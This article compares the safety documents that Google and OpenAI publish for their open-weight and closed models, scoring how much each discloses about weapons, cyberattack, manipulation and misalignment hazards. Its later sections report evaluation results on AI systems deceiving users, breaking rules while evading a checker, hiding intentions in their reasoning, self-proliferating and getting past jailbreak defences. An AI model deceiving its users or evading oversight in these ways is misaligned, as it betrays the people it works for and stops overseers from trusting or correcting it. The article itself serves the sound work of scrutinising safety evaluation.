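# Safety documentation for open and closed AI models from the same developer

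## What safety documents contain and how to compare them

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a safety document for each one, describing which hazards they tested for and what they found. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft do this for both open models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which stay on the company's servers and which customers use through an app or a paid programming interface. The documents differ in name, length and content. These differences come partly from how much the company chose to disclose, partly from how the model reaches its users, and partly from one model being more capable than the other, and a careless comparison confuses these causes.

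### Open-weight and closed models

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

An open-weight model is one whose weights are public, and a closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. People often call open-weight models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and training code. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models itself.

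A developer has less control over a model once people can download it. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, filter requests and answers, check customers' identities, suspend an account, and repair a fault for everyone at once. It can do none of this for a copy running on somebody else's computer. It also can't recall the weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes is true of all open-weight releases. Users can also retrain a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. But some companies let customers retrain closed models through a paid interface, and that can override the safeguards too.

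### Model cards, system cards and technical reports

The model card is the oldest of the document types. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by people at Google, proposed it after researchers had found that commercial face-recognition products made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Those errors were discovered only once the products were in use. The paper, presented at a conference in January 2019, described a record of one or two pages with nine sections, which ranged from basic details and intended use to caveats and did not cover weapons or cyberattacks. The card's central feature was test results broken down by group, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people. The two worked examples were a smile detector and a program that scored comments for toxicity.

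A model is rarely the whole product, though. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a February 2022 Meta paper by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, proposed the system card for products that combine several models with human review and ordinary software. The card would open with a diagram of the parts, link to a model card for each model, and include a walkthrough of an example input. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine and the system to the car around it. "System card" now means a long safety document that covers a model and its filters, monitoring and usage policies.

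The title of a safety document is weak evidence of what it contains. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card is more than thirty pages long. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it said it chose the name "model card" because other people would build systems with the models and make their own decisions about keeping those systems safe. Few developers choose names so carefully. Google uses "model card" for both its closed Gemini models and its open Gemma models, and Microsoft describes its Copilot products in "Transparency Notes". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) treats "model card" and "system card" as two names for the same thing. The boundary between a model and a system is also unsettled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collected 25 definitions of "AI model" and related terms from 13 papers.

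A technical report is written like a research paper and describes how the developer built the model and how well it performs, often with safety as one section among many. Developers also spread material across blog posts, code repositories and companion papers. OpenAI, for example, put the full account of one important gpt-oss experiment in a separate paper. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers post downloadable models, and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 headings. Anyone comparing two models has to gather everything the developer published on each before concluding that something is missing.

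### Frameworks, thresholds and two sorts of test

Much of the safety testing in these documents follows a safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing severe risks and acting on the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with one, including all four compared here. A framework usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. A typical example is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model crosses if it meaningfully helps someone with only a basic relevant technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

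Developers' frameworks cover different hazards. In December 2025, Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's added AI systems that improve themselves. Microsoft's also included radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced autonomy. Google's was the broadest, covering weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). A Google document that omits manipulation therefore leaves a gap under Google's own framework, but the same omission in a Meta document was not a gap under Meta's.

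Developers report two kinds of safety test, and a high score has opposite meanings in the two. In a content-safety evaluation, the tester sends requests that the developer's policy forbids the model to answer and measures how often the model avoids an unsafe reply, so a higher score is better. On OpenAI's harder set of realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe replies 89.5 percent of the time for non-violent hate and 81.7 percent of the time for violent wrongdoing.

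A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help cause severe harm if it complied with requests, so a higher score is more worrying. Testers often first train the model not to refuse, because refusals would hide its capabilities. OpenAI used 108 questions about faults in published laboratory protocols, and had 19 scientists with doctorates answer them for comparison. The median scientist scored 42 percent, and every model tested scored lower.

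Content-safety figures for an open-weight model describe the model as released, and a hostile user can train the safe behaviour out of it. A long table of refusal rates is useful to a business that plans to run the model unmodified, but it provides very little information about severe misuse.

### Four measures of depth

"Depth" is too vague for comparing documents, so it helps to split it into separate measures. One is coverage, meaning which hazards the developer addresses at all. The developer's own framework is a natural checklist for this, though not the only possible one.

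Safety documents can also be compared by how much detail they give about methods and results. The most developed standard for this is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting checklist for tests of chemical and biological capability. It lists what developers should report, including how many questions the test had, who or what graded the answers, which safeguards were switched on, how well human experts did, and what score would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. These details can change how a score should be read. Reed and colleagues give the example of a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 model and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, which looks like no progress. The test's makers, SecureBio, later ran a harder version that required every correct answer instead of one, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had stated which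 version it used, but not that scores on the easier one might have hit a ceiling.

Publication lag is the number of days between a model becoming available and its safety document being published. A long lag matters more for open-weight models. If outsiders find a serious problem in a late document on a closed model, the developer can still restrict access to the model, but it can't recall copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

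The last measure is external review, which can involve very different amounts of checking. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for finding out how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become in the hands of malicious users. METR says it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A reader comparing reviews needs to know who the reviewers were, what the developer let them see, and which question they answered, so a statement that outside experts took part is not enough.

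### The disclosure level

Detail is the hardest of these measures to compare across companies. The disclosure level is a reading aid for comparing it, and no developer or standards body uses it. Each hazard gets its own level, from 0 to 3. The statements in the table are invented, and all concern help with biological weapons.

| Level | What the developer publishes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
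| 0 | No mention of the hazard | "The model writes code and summarises documents. It declines requests for hateful or sexual material." |
| 1 | A claim of testing or safety, with no result | "Before release we tested the model for biological misuse and found no significant concern." |
| 2 | A result, without enough method to interpret it | "The model scored 38 percent on our virology test." |
| 3 | Result, method, comparison, and a judgement against a threshold | "After we trained away its refusals, the model averaged 38 percent over five runs on 200 multiple-choice questions about failed virology experiments. Practising virologists averaged 45 percent. We treat expert-level scores as a warning that our High threshold is near, and judge this model to be below it." |

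The score is 38 percent in both of the last two rows, but only the longer statement has enough detail for a reader to make a specific objection, for instance that multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work.

Mamirov and colleagues grade documents similarly, as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. The disclosure level adds a step between a bare number and a number a reader can interpret, because so many documents fall there. A developer stays at level 2 if it explains its method but doesn't say what the result means for a threshold, or if it offers no useful comparison. For example, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, and a reader could see steady improvement but not how much it mattered. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the tests and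 plausibly matched them on the other three.

Giving each hazard a single score hides differences between its tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable STREAM criteria for one biology test in the o3 document, and 8 of 22 for another. Scoring also takes judgement. Reed and colleagues used a written rubric and had two people score most tests independently, but they still settled a few disagreements by majority vote. A one-level difference between two documents is therefore worth checking before anyone relies on it. A developer may also have a good reason for a low level, since some details of a weapons test would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to give those details to an independent body and publish its confirmation.

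These scores measure what a company reported, not how much safety work it did. A 0 may mean that nobody ran a test, or that the company didn't publish the result. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI mentions in passing that it had earlier run benchmarks on a version of o4-mini, a closed model, that it had retrained to be dangerous. It counts these among the non-public details it shared with outside reviewers. A 3 may reflect a clear account of a weak test. McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly that STREAM rates the reporting, not the quality of the test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they wanted outside audits alongside it.

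### Finding a fair pair

A developer's open model is usually smaller and weaker than its flagship, the most capable model it generally offers. By OpenAI's own figures, gpt-oss-120b beat o3-mini, came close to o4-mini and trailed o3. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, it scored 81.3 percent, against 85.2 for o4-mini and 88.8 for o3. If the gpt-oss card contains less about some hazard than the o3 document, the reason might be that gpt-oss is open or that it is weaker. A model nearer a threshold calls for more tests and safeguards, so there is more to report. Comparing an open model's document directly with a flagship's cannot separate the effect of openness from that of weakness.

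A good matched pair consists of an open and a closed model that one developer released within a few months of each other, under the same version of its safety framework. The two models should score similarly on the same benchmarks or share their underlying technology, and they should take the same kinds of input. Real pairs miss at least one of these conditions. For example, o4-mini is the better match for gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI tested them together on most of the same content-safety measures, but o4-mini accepts images and gpt-oss-120b accepts only text. If a developer has no closely matched pair, its models can still be compared as long as the difference in capability is reported alongside the comparison.

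Even a perfect pair would not have identical documents. The closed model's can describe how the company detects abuse, bans accounts and filters answers. An open model's document has no such section because the company has no such powers over a downloaded copy, and to mark this down as poor disclosure would be a mistake. (It may well be a reason to worry about the release, which is a separate question.)

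The open model's document must also include results from the developer's attacks on its own model. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer can assess a closed model as it will run, with its safeguards in place, but must assess an open one by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. Ordinary testing, in which the developer sends questions and grades the answers, gives only a lower bound on that. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests and training it further on biology data from human experts and on hacking exercises, then ran the dangerous-capability tests again. A closed model's document may not need this part, provided that customers cannot retrain the model.

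Few developers of open models report evaluations suited to open weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four such approaches and looked for them in 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found all four in one family and none in most of the others.

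## Google's Gemma and Gemini documents compared

Google lets anyone download its Gemma models and sells access to its Gemini models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, develops both families. The Gemma Team built the first Gemma models from the research and technology behind Gemini, as it explained in its report *Gemma* (2024).

Gemma 4 and the Gemini 3 generation are the closest recent match. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index covering both families, dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to 19 February 2026 and the Gemma 4 card to 2 April. Version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework was in force on both days. Most of the evidence on the closed Gemini models comes from Google DeepMind's 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and its shorter *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). For the open Gemma models, most of it comes from the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical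 Report* (2026), published in July, after the weights, and from the card that Google DeepMind posts with the weights on Hugging Face.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 are poorly matched in capability. Google called Gemini 3.1 Pro its most advanced model for complex tasks, while the largest Gemma 4 model has about 31 billion weights and can run on a workstation. The benchmark tables in the Gemma 4 report compare the new models with Gemma 3, so they don't show how far Gemma 4 is behind Gemini. Still, Gemma 4 is strong by the standards of fairly recent closed models. With its step-by-step reasoning mode on, the largest version scored 84.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), published thirteen months before Gemma 4's release, listed a score of 64.7 percent for the closed Gemini 2.0 Pro.

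### What Google reports about Gemma 4

The report's fifth numbered section, on safety, opens with the claim that "Gemma 4 undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models." Google then lists five kinds of content that its policies aim to prevent: sexual material involving children, dangerous content (such as instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm), sexually explicit content, hate speech, and harassment. Google says it filtered the training data to remove some personal and other sensitive information, and trained the models to follow the policies.

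Google ran all its tests without safety filters, which is the right condition for an open model. But the models kept their trained refusals, so the tests don't cover a version that a hostile user has retrained.

Google reports that every size of model produced "minimal policy violations" on text and image requests while keeping unjustified refusals low. It also reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. It doesn't give a violation rate, the number of test questions, or the earlier models' scores, although the report includes many measurements elsewhere, such as the audio component's size on disk, which fell from 390 to 87 megabytes.

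In the report's only sentence on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google says that it balances development speed with targeted testing and upholds the framework's commitments. That sentence cites the 2024 announcement of the framework's first version, although Google DeepMind had issued three newer versions by the time the report appeared. Google may have applied a newer version, but readers can't tell which one it used or which of the framework's tests it ran.

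The Hugging Face card adds no safety numbers. It repeats the claim of equal treatment, the five policies and the phrase "minimal policy violations". Its safety section doesn't mention the framework.

### Six hazards side by side

| Hazard | Gemini 3 Pro framework report | Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Gemma 4 report and card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 | 2 | 0 |
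| Cyberattacks | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| AI research | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Misalignment | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Content safety | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are disclosure levels on the scale from 0 to 3. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card stays at 2 because it links to the Gemini 3 Pro report for most of the method. Gemma 4's zeros stay at 0 because the sentence about the framework doesn't name any hazard, though a generous reader might raise them to 1 for that sentence.

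Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for weapons risks in several ways. Experts tried to get its help with successive stages of an attack and compared the answers with what the internet alone provides. The model mainly saved time. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but contained little that wasn't already on the web. On multiple-choice questions, it improved significantly on a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench but showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google also considered early results from a controlled trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro to study whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work in biology. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the relevant capability threshold, which it calls a critical capability level. The 3 for this hazard is a little generous, since Google describes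 the expert exercise without giving scores.

The Gemini documents give enough detail for readers to dispute Google's conclusions. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) defined the weapons threshold in terms of significant help to a low-resourced actor with "dual-use scientific protocols". The newer threshold concerns help that raises the expected harm, at severe scale, in particular scenarios. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, a lower level set to show that a model may be close to the critical one. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench but did not reach the alert threshold under the new definition, which Google describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. A sceptic could argue that Google changed the threshold to suit the model, an argument that is possible only because Google published both definitions.

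Three months later, Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could give "highly accurate and actionable information", whereas Gemini 3 Pro's information had been only "occasionally actionable". Google still judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the threshold because its instructions were not novel or complete enough at critical stages. The Gemma 4 documents contain nothing on weapons beyond the general policy against dangerous content.

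To test Gemini 3 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, Google gave it 12 hard hacking challenges, each with a hidden piece of data to capture. The model solved 11, against 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but Google warned that the comparison was inexact because the newer model had more tools and longer step limits. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 75 attempts succeeded, and it disclosed that the model had found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11. The result took Gemini 3 Pro past the alert threshold. Google then tried 13 more realistic challenges that simulate whole attacks, and the model completed none of them, so Google judged it below the critical level. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported an increase in cyber ability but gave no score.

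The Gemma 4 report contains no cyber results, but it shows a large improvement in programming. The largest model scored 80.0 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, compared with 29.1 for Gemma 3. On a hard set of command-line tasks, it scored 36.0, compared with 4.0 for Gemma 3. These scores are a reason to test for hacking ability, which they don't measure.

Google tested Gemini's ability to manipulate people in a study of 610 participants recruited online. Some talked to a chatbot told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google measured changes in their opinions and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. The chatbot was more effective than the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google found no significant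 difference in the two models' effectiveness. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google reports that the largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 relative to the non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. For Gemma 4, Google only warns developers that language models can generate false or misleading text.

Google tested AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. It left out two that needed internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the others. On a scale that sets a human-written solution at 1, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google says that both averages are below the alert threshold, even though they exceed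 the human score, but it doesn't give the threshold in the card. Google reports nothing comparable for Gemma 4.

For misalignment, Google tested stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own set-up. A model would need both to act against its developer without getting caught. In one stealth challenge, the model plays a customer-support agent that can work faster by breaking rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 awareness challenges. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently.

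Google also published outside testers' finding that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was too weak at stealth and awareness. It also checked whether people could follow the model's written reasoning, and rated 99.98 percent of the transcripts as comprehensible. Neither Gemma 4 document reports any of these checks, although Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation with a reasoning mode of this kind and Google promotes it for building autonomous agents.

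The gap is smallest on content safety. Google left most of this subject out of the Gemini 3 Pro framework report. The nearest result there is an outside test of about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harms to democracy, which found a "low" rate of overtly harmful answers. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives only changes relative to Gemini 3 Pro, the largest being 0.33 percent. It omits the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how often the model breaks policy on difficult requests. The card also covers testing by specialist teams outside the model's development group, and Google says the model met its launch thresholds for child safety.

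### How the open models' safety reporting shrank

Google used to publish much more about its open models. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) compares the largest Gemma 2 model with the closed Gemini models of the time on tests of dangerous capabilities. The Gemma model solved 34 of 76 challenges in one hacking set, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. In a harder internal set of 13 challenges, Gemma solved 1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 4. Gemma did little better than chance on most tests of finding flaws in computer code.

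Google also tested Gemma 2 for self-proliferation, the ability to set up copies of an AI agent on other machines and acquire the resources to keep them running. The model completed none of the ten tasks, not even the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet, but it completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 25. In a persuasion study, 100 people role-played a conversation with the model as old friends catching up. Eighty percent said they felt a personal connection with Gemma 2, compared with 82 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google concluded that the open model was strong at building rapport.

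Most of these results would reach level 2. They have scores, comparisons and a separate paper on the methods, but Google didn't judge them against a threshold. Even then, its reporting on weapons was weaker. Google tested the model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions and described that knowledge as "low", without giving a score.

The Gemma 3 report, published seven months later, no longer included the tests of hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion. The Gemma Team said it had chosen a "streamlined set of evaluations" because thorough testing of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones. It reserved in-depth tests for models that might present a heightened risk. The report still included the weapons-knowledge test and again gave only one result, that knowledge was low.

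Gemma 4's documents lack the section on memorisation in which the two earlier reports measured how often the models reproduced their training data. For Gemma 3, Google searched the memorised text for personal information and found none, whereas the Gemma 4 report only describes filtering the training data. Gemma 4's list of content policies also omits the disclosure of harmful personal information and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, both of which were in the two earlier lists.

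| | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond score, largest model | 34.3% | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| Weapons knowledge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-proliferation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorised training data | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Content safety | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Google published less safety evidence as the models improved. Gemma 2 gets a score of 2 for content safety because Google published its results on public tests of toxicity and bias. The Gemma 4 report adds some text, mainly general advice to developers about bias, misinformation and privacy, but this text contains no results.

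The missing weapons test is the hardest omission to explain. Google said it ran that test on Gemma 3 "owing to enhanced performance on STEM-related tasks", though Gemma 3 scored only 8 points higher than Gemma 2 on the science questions. Gemma 4 scored 42 points higher than Gemma 3, so by Google's own reasoning the case for a weapons test was much stronger in 2026. Google may have run one and kept the result private. The latest hacking scores it has published for a general-purpose Gemma model are still those of Gemma 2, which answered about a third of the science questions correctly.

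In both the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports, Google argued that its release would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available. The Gemma 4 report also omits this argument. Google could have made a similar one, since several larger Chinese open models rank above Gemma 4 in the report's own table of human preferences. Without either that argument or test results, the report gives readers very little basis for assessing Google's general promise to release models only when the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks.

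### The closed flagship's report grew

Google's reporting on its closed models, by contrast, became more detailed. Fortune (2025) had drawn attention to the late release of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, but by July 2025 Google was publishing results against named thresholds. For the weapons questions in the Gemini 2.5 report, it averaged scores over 100 runs and shuffled the answer choices each time. It published the Gemini 3 Pro framework report in November.

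Google's next flagship model, announced on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), has a much longer document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, including about 12 on weapons (the Gemini 3 Pro report had about three), 7 on cyberattacks and 15 on manipulation. For each of these hazards, the report sets out how harm could happen, assesses the model against Google's critical capability levels and includes a section on independent external testing. It also assesses some tracked capability levels, a category found in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Dragan and Popa's companion post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), presents Google's approach to a general audience.

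Some of the new material is about how well the safeguards work. The Gemini 3 Pro report had two short paragraphs on testing them and gave no results. The Argon report has an eight-page chapter on which harmful requests the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

The other large addition is a chapter on loss of control, which begins on page 63 and continues past page 90. It covers stealth, AI research, the assumptions behind Google's overall assessment, and a study of whether the model cheats or exceeds its instructions. In the headings, Google reports that it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

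Only about a dozen pages of the Argon report cover account enforcement, trusted access, filters and tests of safeguards, which mostly apply only to a model that Google runs itself. Most of the rest covers what the model can do and how it tends to behave, which Google could also report for an open model.

### What "the same rigorous safety evaluations" could mean

Google doesn't say which evaluations Gemma 4 shares with Gemini. The narrow interpretation, that both families go through the same content-safety tests, is plausible because every result in the Gemma 4 safety section concerns content policy and some of the categories match. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card has separate results for text requests, image requests, requests in multiple languages, the tone of refusals, and unjustified refusals. In the Gemma 4 report, Google mentions text, images and unjustified refusals but gives no safety results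 by language, although it advertises support for more than 140 languages. Neither document has a separate safety result for audio, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and three of the five Gemma 4 models accept.

Readers could not compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemma 4 even if the tests were identical. Google compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemma 4 with earlier Gemma models, and gives no violation rate for any of them. If Google ran the same tests on both families, it already has scores on the same scale and could publish them in one table. It did this for dangerous capabilities in the Gemma 2 report, and OpenAI did it for content safety with gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini.

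On the broad interpretation, Google also ran Gemini 3 Pro's severe-risk tests on Gemma 4. Experts would have tried to get help with weapons from the model, and Google would have given it the hard hacking challenges, measured its influence on hundreds of people, and tested it for stealth. Neither Gemma 4 document mentions any of these tests.

The report's wording is evidence against the broad interpretation. The Gemma 4 sentence about balancing development speed with "targeted safety testing" is almost the same as one in the Gemma 3 report, where it ends the paragraph explaining why the Gemma Team ran a reduced set of tests. The repetition suggests that Gemma 4 also had a reduced set, though Google may just have reused the sentence.

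Google could defend a reduced set of evaluations with the Gemma 3 principle. Gemini 3 Pro was below every critical capability level, so a weaker model built from related technology probably is too. This is a reasonable argument about ability, but it is a reason to skip evaluations, so it can't support a claim to have run the same ones. It is also less convincing for misalignment and content safety, which depend heavily on how each model was trained, so a weaker model could be more willing to deceive people than a stronger one.

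Cyberattacks are a problem for the principle even as an argument about ability. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded the alert threshold, and Google kept extra safeguards in place as a precaution. The same score would have been less reassuring for Gemma 4, because Google could not have relied on safeguards such as request filters.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps because they have Gemma 4's weights. A well-equipped laboratory could retrain the model to remove its refusals, then run RE-Bench and LAB-Bench, which were both developed outside Google. Google's own hacking challenges and expert weapons scenarios would be harder to reproduce. Outside testing would measure what Gemma 4 can do, but only Google can say which tests it ran before releasing the weights.

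## OpenAI's gpt-oss model card and GPT system cards compared

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model, with a separate safety document, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Both releases came under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI ran many of the same tests on both models. This makes its two documents much easier to compare than Google's.

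GPT-5 has two main parts, a fast model and a slower one called gpt-5-thinking that reasons step by step before answering. gpt-oss also reasons step by step, so gpt-5-thinking is the closer match, though it is considerably stronger. On the hard portion of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2 percent, gpt-oss-120b scored 30.0, and o3, a closed model OpenAI had released that April, scored 31.6. OpenAI compared both newer models with o3 on dangerous capabilities, so o3 is a common reference point for the two documents.

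### Eight hazards side by side

| Hazard | gpt-oss card | GPT-5 card | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | 2 | 2 | Same two sets of test questions |
| Jailbreaks | 2 | 2 | Human attackers also tested GPT-5 |
| Instruction hierarchy | 2 | 2 | Four kinds of test for gpt-oss, two for GPT-5 |
| Hallucination | 2 | 2 | GPT-5 results include real ChatGPT conversations |
| Deception | 0 | 2 | No test of gpt-oss |
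| Biological and chemical weapons | 3 | 3 | Only gpt-oss had extra training in biology for the tests |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 3 | Only gpt-oss had extra training in hacking for the tests |
| AI self-improvement | 3 | 3 | Three tests for gpt-oss, six for GPT-5 |

These are disclosure levels on the scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI publishes no pass mark for the first five hazards, so neither document could score above 2 on them. The two documents' levels differ only on deception, whereas those of Google's documents for Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro differed on five of the six hazards.

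OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with the closed o4-mini in 11 categories on its harder set of content-safety conversations. The open model did better in nine, tied on extremism, and did worse on violent wrongdoing, scoring 81.7 percent against 84.5 percent. In its commentary, OpenAI mentions the shortfall on violent wrongdoing only for gpt-oss-20b. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also reports that the fast GPT-5 model did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on threatening hate and sexual exploitation, though its researchers judged the sexual material to be of low severity.

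OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-thinking against known jailbreaks. Across four kinds of harmful request, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe replies 97.9 to 99.3 percent of the time, and gpt-5-thinking 99.5 to 99.9 percent. The gpt-oss results matter mainly to a company that runs the model unmodified behind its own chatbot, since an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model instead of jailbreaking it.

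The instruction hierarchy is the order of priority among the people who give a model instructions. A company that builds a chatbot writes standing instructions for it, and the model should follow them even when a user tells it not to. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b kept its standing instructions secret 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 99.3 percent for o4-mini. When a user tried to make the model produce a forbidden phrase, gpt-oss-120b avoided it 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why, and warned that developers may find it harder to use standing instructions to prevent jailbreaks of gpt-oss.

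In its launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI wrote that the models perform comparably to its frontier models on internal safety benchmarks, and that developers would get "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models." Readers can check this claim against the gpt-oss model card, where it holds for disallowed content and jailbreaks but not for the instruction hierarchy or hallucination. Google made a similar claim about Gemma 4, but readers had no way to check it.

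A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI measured hallucinations with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without letting the models search the web. The scores for o4-mini are almost identical in the two documents, so readers can compare the other models' scores across them.

| Model | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 17% | 78% |
| o4-mini (closed) | 23–24% | 75% |
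| gpt-5-thinking-mini (closed) | 22% | 26% |
| o3 (closed) | 54% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking (closed) | 55% | 40% |

OpenAI attributed the poor result for gpt-oss to its size, since smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. The result for gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that size is only part of the reason. That model answered about as many questions correctly as o4-mini but gave roughly a third as many wrong answers, because it declined to answer far more often. OpenAI could have trained gpt-oss to decline more often too. For GPT-5, OpenAI also checked answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and found that gpt-5-thinking made 65 percent fewer false claims than o3.

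Deception is the only hazard that OpenAI tested for in GPT-5 but not in gpt-oss. OpenAI defines it as misrepresenting to the user what the model did or how it reasoned. When given impossible coding tasks, gpt-5-thinking deceived the user in 17 percent of them, compared with 47 percent for o3. When OpenAI disabled the web-browsing tool that a task required, the rates were 11 percent for gpt-5-thinking and 61 percent for o3. OpenAI also used an automated monitor to check the models' reasoning in a large set of realistic conversations. The monitor flagged deception in about 2.1 percent of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 4.8 percent of o3's.

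OpenAI could have run most of these tests on gpt-oss. It trained the open models with techniques similar to those it used for o3 and built them to write code and browse the web, two settings in which o3 often deceived people. The GPT-5 card also reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found covert or deceptive actions in about 4 percent of gpt-5-thinking's test runs, but in 28 percent for a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. This result is even more relevant to open weights because anyone with the right skills can make such a version of gpt-oss. OpenAI made one itself but published no deception results for it.

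The gpt-oss card does have a short passage on the models' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. OpenAI didn't train the models to make this reasoning look acceptable, because earlier research had found that a model trained this way can learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI hoped that developers would monitor the reasoning for misbehaviour. This is useful advice, but the passage reports no finding about whether gpt-oss deceives people, so the disclosure level stays at 0.

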